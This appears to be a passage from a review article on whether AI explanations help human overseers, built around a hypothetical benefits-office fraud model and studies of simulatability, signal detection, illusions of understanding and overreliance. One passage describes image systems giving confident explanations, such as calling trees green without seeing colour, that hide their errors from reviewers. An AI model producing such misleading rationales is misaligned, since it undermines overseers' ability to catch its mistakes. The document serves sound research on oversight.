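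These results make it risky to use AI models in place of people in such tests. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but everyone had been given strict rules for what an explanation implied. When Hong and Roth asked people simply to guess, the AI judge matched their yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained model instead of human predictors, citing a positive correlation between simulatability and people's ratings of how useful explanations are. Usefulness ratings may correlate with prediction accuracy more closely than plausibility ratings do, but a department still has to test its own officers to learn what they can predict.

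### Judging which outputs are wrong

Predicting a model's answers and knowing when they are wrong are different skills. Chen and colleagues also had the models guess which of two replies people had preferred. The models were right less often on this task than on the yes/no questions (66.7% against 75.9%), but their explanations were more precise (89.0% against 79.8%).

An overseer who has her own standard of what is right can make use of a model's predictable mistakes. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The rule is poor, but anyone who knows it can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer. To test whether overseers use such knowledge, an experimenter has to give them a mix of correct and incorrect outputs and record which they accept.

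Two rates summarise the results. *H* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, combines these rates into a measure of discrimination, *d*′, and a measure of bias, *c*:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. In the theory, each flag seems more or less convincing to the officer, and she accepts the flags that seem convincing enough to exceed some threshold. *d*′ is how much more convincing correct flags seem to her than wrong ones on average, measured in standard deviations. *c* is the position of her threshold, and a lower *c* means she accepts flags more readily.

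Signal detection theory measures an overseer's threshold for accepting a flag (*c*) separately from her ability to tell correct flags from incorrect ones (*d*′). An explanation that lowers *c* without changing *d*′ has only persuaded her. If *d*′ rises, she has gained information about which flags are correct.

Suppose 70% of the fraud model's flags are correct, and the department tries two kinds of written reason, A and B. The numbers in this example are invented.

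| | Correct flags accepted (*H*) | Wrong flags accepted (*F*) | Right decisions | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 64% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Explanation A | 0.85 | 0.70 | 68.5% | 0.51 | −0.78 |
| Explanation B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 73.5% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

An officer is right when she accepts a correct flag or overrules a wrong one, so her accuracy is 0.7*H* + 0.3(1 − *F*). For explanation A, this is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.685.

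A hardly changed *d*′, but it raised the share of right decisions by 4.5 percentage points, so it would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. Officers accepted more flags, both correct and wrong, and their accuracy rose because most flags were correct. For every 1,000 flags, they accepted 105 more correct ones and 60 more wrong ones, so 60 more people had their payments stopped by mistake.

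The officers with explanation A were still less accurate than the model, whose flags were correct 70% of the time. Further persuasion could not have helped them much, because if *d*′ stays at 0.52, even the best possible threshold gives an accuracy of about 70.5%. The officers with explanation B were more accurate than the model alone because they overruled 70% of its wrong flags while still accepting three-quarters of the correct ones.

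A lower *c* can be helpful. If 98% of flags were correct, an officer who overruled 30% of them would be too suspicious, and persuading her to accept more would prevent mistakes. But telling her to accept more flags would have the same effect, so fewer mistakes would not show that the explanation had taught her anything.

To calculate *H* and *F*, the department needs to know which flags were correct, including the ones officers overruled. Everyday work does not supply this information, so the department would have to test officers on old claims for which investigators followed up every flag.

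The test would also need many claims. If one officer judges 100 flags, of which 30 are wrong, the 95% margin of error around a *d*′ of 0.52 is roughly ±0.54, nearly as large as the improvement from B. The formula also assumes that officers' impressions of correct flags vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. If they don't, *d*′ can change when only the officer's threshold has changed. Researchers can check this assumption by asking officers how confident they are in each decision and calculating *H* and *F* at several levels of confidence.

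### Explaining back

The officer's decisions to accept or reject flags don't show her reasoning. She could correctly predict that the model will flag a claim with two changes of bank details and still believe that it has detected an attempt to hide money. An experimenter could discover this by asking her to explain, in her own words, why the model flagged the claim and what would have changed its decision. Someone who knows how the model behaves would then mark her answer. Mueller and colleagues recommend following prediction tasks with interviews to study how people picture an AI system.

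Comprehension is hard to test mainly because people can talk well about things they cannot do. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the ability to discuss a field as its practitioners do, without being able to practise it, *interactional expertise*. Collins acquired it by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In one test, he and a physicist each answered questions about the field in writing, and most of the specialists who read the answers could not tell who was the physicist.

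Collins and Evans think interactional expertise takes long immersion in a community, and that people who have it can make sound judgements about the field. But the officer could pass the test with much less expertise. If the marker was listening for stock phrases from the written reasons, the officer could get full marks by repeating them.

In a harder version of the test, the officer writes an explanation that a colleague must use to predict the next flag. Stock phrases would be little help. *CLUES* (2022), a collection of classification tasks with explanations written by human teachers, reports a similar comparison. The best teachers often got nearly everything right, but people who learned from their explanations did significantly worse on many tasks. Those who learned from the worst teachers mostly did no better than chance. So a colleague's failure would not prove that the officer had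 misunderstood, since even the best teachers, who understood the tasks, could not put everything they knew into writing.

### Performing after the explanation is withdrawn

An explanation may help the officer only while she can see it. That help is enough if the explanation is always on her screen, but she may not have learned anything about the model. To test for learning, the department could remove the explanations after a month and see whether officers who had used them still made better decisions than officers who never had.

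Shi and colleagues used a similar design in a 2025 study of how well AI models transfer knowledge to people. The 118 participants first discussed with a model how to solve a problem, then had to carry out the solution alone. They could not copy the model's work at that stage, so their results depended on what they had learned from the conversation. Models that scored higher on standard benchmarks generally led to better results, but there were notable exceptions, so a department could not assume that a more capable model would teach its officers more.

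Researchers need to measure performance as well as acceptance. *Beyond Scores* (2026) compared trainee teachers who used an AI assessment tool that explained its judgements with trainees who used one that gave only results. Between tests at the start and end, typical errors fell in both groups, but large errors fell most sharply among the trainees who had received explanations. The explanations also seemed to make trainees more willing to accept the system, but measuring acceptance alone would not have shown that their judgement had improved.

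Which kind of explanation looks best can depend on whether it is still available during the test. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the same explanations to an AI judge, which could read them while making its predictions, and to AI students, which trained on them and then made predictions without them. A model's step-by-step reasoning helped in both tests. For explanations that pointed out the most important sentences or words in a passage, the benefit to the judge did not reliably predict the benefit to the students. If people are similar, a reason that helps the officer with the flag in front of her may not teach her to recognise the next one.

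### Comparing with no explanation, empty text and a false explanation

All these tests need something to compare the explanation with. A group that receives no explanation shows how well officers do with only their own knowledge and practice. Practice can matter a lot because, as Mueller and colleagues note, experiments of this kind tend to make people explain the system to themselves. An officer who has to predict 20 flags may start to notice patterns even if no one gives her reasons.

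But a written reason also gives the officer something to read, makes her spend longer on the claim, and suggests that someone has looked into it. Another group could therefore receive empty text of the same length, such as "the system assessed this claim using the information on file". If this lowers *c* as much as a real reason does, officers are responding to the presence of a reason rather than its content. Pruthi and colleagues' random highlights served much the same purpose in their test with people. Without that comparison, 69% accuracy might have looked like evidence that the attention highlights worked.

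A third group could get a false explanation, for example a reason taken from a different flag. What its results mean depends on the test:

- In a simulation test, false reasons should make predictions worse if officers pay attention to the content, as happened when Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. If predictions don't change, officers are probably ignoring the reasons.
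- When officers judge which flags are wrong, a false reason may contradict the file, and someone who checks will notice. If officers accept as many flags with false reasons as with true ones, the true reasons are probably working by persuasion.

The department would have to run this comparison on closed claims, since a false reason on a live claim could lead an officer to stop somebody's rent money. It should also tell officers afterwards which reasons were false, so that they don't use them in their work.

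A test could also vary how a reason is worded while keeping the evidence the same. In their comparison of explanation types, Hong and Roth took the sentence that had most influenced a model's answer and inserted it into a fixed template. This raised the AI judge's rate of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence, the improvement was only about 2 points. The rewriting may have lost some detail, but the greater fluency did not make up for it.

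### What the scores can hide

An officer can pass a simulation test by rote. She might memorise that the model flags claims with two changes of bank details and a recent move, and predict nearly every flag without knowing why the model flags those claims. Testers can make this less likely by including claims that differ from the ones she studied, but they have to decide how different those claims should be.

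The choice of test cases also affects the results. In Hong and Roth's study with people, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of six, depending on how the researchers had altered the questions. Chen and colleagues recommend that a model's users or developers choose the kinds of case they care about. For the benefits office, those should include claims from people who have recently left a violent partner, even though such claims are rare, because an officer could score 95% on a random sample and still be wrong about all of them.

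A low score can be misleading too. In Chen and colleagues' test, people may have to use general knowledge that the model doesn't share. In their hypothetical example, a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores would expect it to answer that pigs can too. If the model has wrongly learned that pigs are not omnivores, it will answer no, and the reader will lose a mark even though she understood the explanation and the model followed it. A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, because one of their models' answers varied, even a perfect predictor could have achieved only 77.8% of the possible improvement for that model.

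An overseer may also need only some of the skills a test measures. The official who approves the fraud model for use throughout the department has to anticipate how it will treat many kinds of claimant, so a broad simulation test suits her job. The officer who reviews single flags mainly needs a high *d*′. She might be bad at predicting which claims the model will flag, since she never sees the ones it passes, and still be very good at spotting wrong flags. She does not need to perform without the reasons if she will always have them, or to explain the model to a colleague if her job is only to overrule it. A supervisor who has to notice when the model's behaviour changes needs to know what it normally does. She could be tested by replacing the model with an altered version and timing how long she takes to notice.

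## Whether people can tell when they have understood

Research on teaching and explanation suggests that people often feel they have understood more than they have. They are especially bad at noticing what an explanation leaves out, and better at judging whether they have taken in what it states. So the benefits officer's department probably needs to test how well she predicts the model, rather than just ask her whether she has understood a reason.

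### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand how things work in more depth than they do. They called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
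2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. Someone might rate her understanding of a zip at 5, write that the slider pushes the teeth together, and then realise that she doesn't know why they stay together.

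People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise reports that adults judge these other kinds of knowledge much more accurately, so the illusion is not just a general tendency to boast.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for people overestimating their own understanding. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have observed. They assume that because they can name a device's main parts, they know how those parts work. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, whereas they know what it takes to name a capital city. And they seldom have to explain complicated things, so they get little practice. The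 officer can name several of the fraud model's inputs, but nobody has told her what a complete account of a flag would include.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. If the officer's screen always supplies a reason, she may come to think she knows the reason herself.

Her power over claimants probably doesn't make the illusion much worse. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) replicated the illusion in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

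There is some dispute about what the falling ratings mean. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people may answer an easier question than the one the researcher meant. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, an officer who says she understands how the fraud model works may mean she knows how to process a flag. Rozenblit and Keil trained their participants on the scale, which should have reduced this confusion, but a department that sends its officers a one-line survey question gives them no such training.

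Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that people also lower their ratings of their own understanding after explaining something unrelated, so the fall may be partly a general loss of confidence. If explaining how a zip works makes the officer less sure that she understands the fraud model, she still hasn't found out what she has misunderstood about it.

### Lectures that feel clear

The officer receives her explanations from someone else, so she is more like a student at a lecture than a person trying to explain a zip. The best-known experiment on lecture audiences is also one of the weakest. In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on game theory as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an authority on the application of mathematics to human behaviour. They coached him to fill the talk with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver it with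 warmth and humour. The audience was 55 educators and mental health professionals, some of whom watched a recording. Most rated the lecture favourably, and none detected the hoax.

The researchers didn't test what the listeners had learned, or compare their responses with those of another audience who heard the actor give a sensible lecture. The questionnaire asked, for example, whether he seemed interested in his subject and had stimulated their thinking, but not whether they had understood him. Later experiments varied both a lecture's content and the lecturer's expressiveness. In a 1982 review of these experiments, Philip Abrami and colleagues concluded that expressiveness had a substantial effect on ratings and a small one on test scores, while the reverse was true for content.

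Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the Dr. Fox experiment in 2014 and added a question about learning. Students still enjoyed the lecture, but they did not think they had learned much. The original audience may therefore have been entertained without being misled about how much they understood. Similarly, a department that asks its officers how satisfied they are with a model's reasons would have trouble telling from the answers whether the officers think they understand those reasons.

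In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two versions of a video, about a minute long, on why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version, the lecturer stood upright, spoke fluently and looked at the camera. In the other, she hunched over her notes and spoke haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version predicted that they would remember about half the material ten minutes later, while those who saw the halting version predicted about a quarter. When tested, both groups remembered about a quarter.

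So the students who saw the halting lecturer were roughly right, and the other lecturer's fluency made the rest overconfident. But the test measured memory for a very short lesson, and a fluent lecturer might well hold students' attention better over a whole term.

Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard into two groups. In one lesson, the first group listened to a polished lecture while the second worked on the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The two groups swapped methods for another lesson. Students scored higher on a problem-solving test after working on the problems themselves, but they felt they had learned less. Each difference was about half a standard deviation.

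In this experiment, students felt they had learned more from the method that taught them less. Deslauriers and colleagues thought that students mistook the effort of working on problems for a sign of poor learning. If the benefits office let its officers choose, they might likewise prefer reading polished explanations to working out the model's behaviour from old claims, even if they learned less from the explanations.

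### Why the feeling can mislead

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that feeling one understands something is poor evidence of understanding it. He attributed the feeling largely to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. Believers in alchemy and in Ptolemy's astronomy presumably felt that they understood their subjects too. For Trout, a good explanation has to describe the world accurately, whether or not people find it satisfying. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) draws on Keil's experiments to argue that modern scientists may also overestimate how deeply they understand things.

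C. Thi Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) explains why an unreliable feeling of understanding can do so much harm. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a way to decide when to stop, and Nguyen thinks they often stop when things feel clear. Anyone who can make an idea feel clear to people who don't understand it can therefore get them to stop too soon. He gives conspiracy theories as one example and bureaucratic measures as another, since numbers are easy to compare, repeat and use in an argument.

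The figure "+0.31" on the officer's screen could have this effect. If the figure gives her a false belief about the claimant, she might correct it by looking at the file, but she may never open the file if the figure also makes the case feel clear.

Stephen Grimm (2009), in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding*, defended the feeling, arguing that it can be reliable when a person's background beliefs are accurate. A good mechanic knows engines, so the feeling that a diagnosis makes sense deserves some trust. The alchemists' mistake was in their beliefs about matter, so their example doesn't show that the feeling is useless to everyone. On this account, the officer has some reason to trust the feeling when she judges whether a claimant's story makes sense, because she knows how claimants live. She has less reason to trust it with the model, since she has few accurate background beliefs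 about how the model works.

Feeling confused can also be useful. A student who feels lost may reread a page or ask a question, and an officer who can't understand a reason may examine the claim more carefully. The main danger is that a reason will seem clear when it isn't.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, asks whether scientists generally suffer from illusions of understanding, given that scientific explanations are always incomplete. He argues that scientists who are aware of this incompleteness treat their explanations as provisional, and he recommends methods that can expose errors, such as committing to a hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the results. Before seeing the model's decisions, the officer could similarly write down which claims she expects it to flag.

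### Lay users of an explained model

Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to AI. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether borrowers would default. The model used seven facts about each borrower and was correct about 83% of the time. Participants played private lenders deciding whom to lend to. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI.

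The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method of calculating feature importance scores. SHAP takes the difference between one borrower's predicted risk of default and the average prediction, here 32%, and divides it among the facts about that borrower. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Participants saw 16 borrowers at a time in a table, with red shading for facts that raised the predicted risk and blue for those that lowered it. They could also invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

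Forty people took part supervised by video call, and 107 took part online unsupervised. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A rating of 4 meant they understood the relative importance of the different facts, and 7 meant they also understood exact effects and how the facts interacted.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After studying predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
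| After studying the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting what the model would do | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how their predictions had turned out | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges contained the model's prediction for a borrower, and in the other two they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Supervised participants averaged 2.85 correct answers and online participants 2.66, while guessing would have averaged about 1.86. By the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online ones rated their understanding lower than they had after studying the explanations.

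On average, the online participants were less confident at the end than before they received any explanation. They had been more confident in their individual predictions than the supervised participants, although their predictions were further from the model's.

The study supports the idea of an illusion, but the fall in ratings may exaggerate it. The average rating after the explanations was not far above 4, which means understanding only relative importance. A participant could understand that much and still choose the wrong range for a particular borrower, so some people may have lowered their ratings because the test was hard. Everyone who took the test had also seen the explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to the scores.

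Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their remarks show how the mistakes arose. All six realised that the facts interacted, but they often misjudged how much. One participant saw that some self-employed people in rural areas had a high predicted risk and remembered this as a rule, missing that gender also affected those predictions. Some participants found it hard to tell which patterns they noticed applied to other borrowers. The officer made the same kind of mistake when she concluded that two changes of bank details were always enough for a flag.

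### Reading in what the explanation leaves out

SHAP's scores simplify a complicated model, so a misunderstanding could come from the scores or from the reader. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, removed this uncertainty by using models simple enough to explain with complete accuracy. They told 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, that the models predicted the risk of chronic disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

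- a chart showing how important each health measurement was to the model overall
- a map showing how the prediction for one patient would change if two measurements changed
- a counterfactual giving a small change that would reverse one patient's prediction
- the model itself, as a decision tree or as an equation with a table of its weights

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle one statement but not the other. For instance, the importance chart showed how much the model relied on insulin and body mass index, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. Anyone who concluded from the chart that higher values raised the predicted risk was relying on their own assumption.

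People correctly judged what the explanation stated 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the importance chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse at recognising what the explanation left out. Even with counterfactuals, which gave the best result, only 39% realised they could not infer the answer. The map and the chart conveyed their stated content best, but they also led more people to draw unsupported conclusions than counterfactuals did.

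Confidence was a useful guide to understanding when the explanation contained the answer to a question. For every type of explanation, people who answered these questions correctly were more confident than people who got them wrong. Confidence was misleading when the explanation did not contain the answer, because people who recognised this were less confident than people who did not. This second difference was statistically significant for the importance chart and for the model itself, but not for the map or the counterfactual.

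The questionnaire may have been part of the problem. Each person answered eight questions, and "impossible to infer" was the right answer to four of them, but people chose it less than twice on average. Survey participants may expect most questions to have an answer, much as some French students defined a made-up word when they could have said they didn't know it. But an overseer is under similar pressure, because she has to accept or overrule the flag and cannot say that the reason doesn't tell her enough.

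Xuan and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation was easy to understand. People rated the map and the importance chart easiest, and these did convey their stated content best. So if the officer says that a reason is clear, her department can take this as some evidence that she knows what it says, but should not conclude that she knows what else she would need to find out.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar material

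A misplaced feeling of understanding matters most when the system is wrong. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers. They asked the systems the same questions about photographs and computer-generated scenes in colour and then with the colour removed, and kept only the questions that a system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly without it. Participants always saw the colour images and did not know that the colour had been removed for the systems. Eighty participants saw the answers with explanations, and another 80 saw the same answers without them.

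One system classified a summer scene as autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". Its input contained no green, so it must have inferred the colour from the context. Explanations like this hid the systems' problem with colour when they might have revealed it. Adding explanations to wrong answers raised the average rating of the systems' colour recognition from about 1.7 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, and of their overall competence from about 1.7 to 2.0.

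These ratings are still low, because people could see that the answers were wrong. Some of the higher ratings for other abilities may have been deserved, since an explanation can show that a system recognised an object's shape correctly even though it got the answer wrong. But the systems could not see colour at all, so the higher rating for colour was a mistake. The participants rated what the systems could do, not their own understanding, so the result is indirect evidence about whether people felt they understood. It does show that an explanation can leave someone with a less accurate idea of a system.

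People are better at judging whether an AI system is right when they know the material. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, asked 96 English speakers to judge a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. Half the digits were familiar and half were in Kannada, an Indian script. Each reading came with three similar examples from the network's training data as an explanation. Among the answers that clearly called a reading right or wrong, people identified 77% of the network's mistakes on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada digits. They recognised nearly all its correct readings of familiar digits and 90% of those in Kannada.

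Participants were partly aware of the difficulty, since they gave more answers near the middle of the scale for Kannada digits. But their trust in the system and satisfaction with it did not differ significantly between the two scripts. They rated the helpfulness of explanations of mistakes at 3.71 out of 5 for Kannada digits and 3.49 for familiar digits, even though they spotted far fewer of the Kannada mistakes.

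Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people find mistakes in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment can't establish this, because every participant saw explanations. It does show that people can call an explanation helpful while missing most of the errors it accompanies.

### Numbers and empty reasons

Knowledge of AI gives less protection than one might expect. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no AI training videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava. All three robots made the same moves. One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language, another only announced what it was doing, and the third displayed numbers without labels. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible action was, but participants did not know this and could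 not see which number belonged to which action.

The AI students ranked the robot that displayed numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions. People without AI training showed no preference among the three robots on intelligence, even between the one that displayed meaningless numbers and the one that gave reasons. Both groups ranked the numbers last for understandability, which suggests people can recognise an explanation they cannot use. But the students' odds of ranking the numbers higher on understandability were about nine times those of the other group. The students had recently taken exams on the method that produced such numbers, and may have assumed they could work out what the numbers meant. Ehsan and colleagues collected only rankings and comments, so they could not check whether any of the students had worked this out.

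Explanations can also influence people without containing any information. In a 1978 study, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the request was for five pages, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard that the person was in a rush, and 93% if they heard only that the person had to make copies. When it was for twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed if they heard about the rush.

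Researchers now call such reasons *placebic*, after placebo pills. Ehsan and colleagues cite work by Malin Eiband and colleagues which found that placebic explanations can also make people trust AI systems. A person can trust a system, or give up a place in a queue, without feeling that she has understood anything. But the photocopier results suggest that an officer may be most likely to accept an empty reason for a routine flag, which she handles quickly and regards as unimportant.

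### How far the AI evidence reaches

Most of these experiments used systems simple or old by current standards. The random forest and the robots' learning method are much simpler than a language model, and two of the three image systems used a reduced version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Current models write much more fluent explanations. This could strengthen the illusion, as fluency did with Carpenter's students, but they may also give more useful information.

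In Hong and Roth's small experiment, explanations likewise made people more confident but hardly improved their predictions. The experiment used GPT-4, a 2023 model that is also no longer current.

### What corrects the illusion

Rozenblit and Keil's participants became less confident when they tried to explain a mechanism, but this doesn't always happen. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 48% of the supervised participants lowered their ratings after writing an explanation, compared with 25% of the online participants. The supervised group spent about eleven minutes writing and the online group about seven. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining helps only people willing to put effort into it. An officer who had to type an explanation for every flag might soon start pasting in the same sentence each time.

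What people have to explain also matters. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Kling quotes a summary of research by Philip Fernbach and colleagues on political policies. Explaining in detail how a policy would work made people less sure that they understood it and moderated their views. Listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it had neither effect. A supervisor who asks the officer why she accepted a flag is asking for a list of reasons. Asking her how the model got from the claim to the score would be a better way to expose a gap in her understanding.

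Even if the officer admits that she doesn't understand the model, she might go on accepting the same flags. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of these experiments in 2021 with larger samples. Explaining a policy still made people less confident that they understood it, but it did not make their views more moderate.

In Chromik and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of their own understanding barely changed while they answered the test questions, but fell when they saw the model's actual predictions next to their own. After that stage, 45% of the supervised participants and 67% of the online ones lowered their ratings. The comparison also showed participants which predictions they had got wrong. One said that the procedure had exposed misconceptions, and another thought that repeating it would lead to a much better understanding. Nobody repeated it, so the study doesn't show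 whether seeing their mistakes would have helped participants predict the model better.

It also doesn't show whether they stayed corrected, because each session lasted about half an hour. Research on students gives some reason to doubt that they did. Nathaniel Foster and colleagues (2017) followed a university course with thirteen exams and asked students to predict their score before each one. The students learned their actual score every time but were still overconfident at the end of the course. The benefits officer rarely learns how a case turned out, and so would get much less feedback than these students did.

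## Whether explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes

A benefits officer who overestimates how well she understands the fraud model might still be good at spotting its wrong flags. In experiments, though, explanations have not reliably helped people catch an AI system's mistakes. In several, people who saw explanations accepted more of the system's outputs, both right and wrong, and in others the explanations made little difference. The clearest exceptions come from tasks where people could use the explanation to check the answer themselves.

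### Why a person and an AI can do worse than the AI alone

The officer can err by accepting a wrong flag, which is called overreliance, or by overruling a correct one, which is called under-reliance. Her involvement makes decisions more accurate only if she overrules more wrong flags than correct ones, which is difficult when the model is fairly good. Suppose 75 of every 100 flags are correct and she overrules a fifth of the correct ones. She has introduced 15 errors, so she must catch 15 of the 25 wrong flags to do as well as someone who accepts every flag.

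Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time and drew on more than one kind of input. When they saw only its overall advice, they responded appropriately 61.8% of the time, either following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice. The figure was 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each kind of input and a written explanation. In both cases, they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

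To improve on an AI system, a person has to get right some of the cases that it gets wrong. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, summarise research on why people often fail to do this. Chacha Chen and colleagues argue that explanations help only people who have some extra knowledge or intuition to judge the AI's answer or reasoning with. Zhang and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence in each answer helped them adjust their trust but did not improve their decisions, because they and the AI made mistakes on the same cases. The officer knows things about claimants that the model doesn't. But if the model learned from investigators who found the same things suspicious as she does, she and the model will often be wrong on the same cases.

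An officer with forty flags to clear by five o'clock also has limited attention, and good reason to look for checks she can skip. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They traced automation bias to the way people divide their attention, and found that people skip their own checks most often when they have a lot to think about. Language models may make this worse, because they give fluent reasons equally confidently on every subject.

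A department might accept a few more mistakes overall if the officer caught the most harmful ones, such as stopping payments to someone with nowhere to live. Average accuracy figures like these count every error equally, so they don't measure whether she catches the most harmful ones.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

In early studies, explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, but only when the AI was more accurate than either the person alone or the person and AI together, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three sets of problems. People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase this gain.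 They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The results of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* follow the same pattern. For each percentage point the extra detail added to acceptance of correct advice, it added 0.88 points to acceptance of wrong advice. If participants had simply become more willing to accept any advice, the two increases would have been equal. The extra detail therefore mostly changed their threshold for accepting advice (*c*) and did little to improve how well they told right from wrong (*d*′). Appropriate reliance still rose by about five points, because three-quarters of the advice was correct.

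Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the style of an explanation matters. They recruited 320 paid participants through the website Prolific. Half judged from a table of facts whether someone earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw predictions by GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, that were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions. The others also saw explanations that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

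No style of explanation changed how accurate people were. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The persuasive style had a slightly weaker effect that could be due to chance, and the extreme style seemed to have an even weaker one, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. A department therefore could not avoid the problem just by banning persuasive language, since neutral explanations had the clearest effect on how often people followed the prediction.

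In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at correct and wrong predictions. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of correct ones, and in some conditions more. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling the two apart. About 30% of the people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either persuasive style, though this difference was not statistically significant. Telling participants after each decision whether they had been right didn't prevent the extra reliance.

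Longer explanations may persuade more people. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to label three news excerpts each as left, centre or right. The workers then saw a GPT-4 model's label with either a brief explanation of one sentence or a detailed one of three bullet points, and chose again. They changed 7.5% of their labels after a brief explanation and 20% after a detailed one. When they had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its label in 10 of 68 cases after a brief explanation and 32 of 76 after a detailed one.

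The researchers compared these labels with a standard rating of each article's publisher. With detailed explanations, 14 changes made a worker's label match the publisher's rating, and 14 made it stop matching. With brief explanations, there were five of each. Agreement with the AI rose from 68% to 76% when the AI's label matched the rating, and from 55% to 68% when it didn't. Confidence rose by nearly half a point on a seven-point scale in both cases.

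So the workers accepted more of the AI's labels without getting any better at choosing among them. But political leaning is partly a matter of opinion, and a worker who moved away from the publisher's rating may have had good reason to. Wang and colleagues also had no group that saw the AI's label without an explanation, so some workers may have been following the label rather than the explanation. The difference between brief and detailed explanations is better evidence that the explanations had an effect, although the AI gave a different label in the two versions for 8 of the 60 articles.

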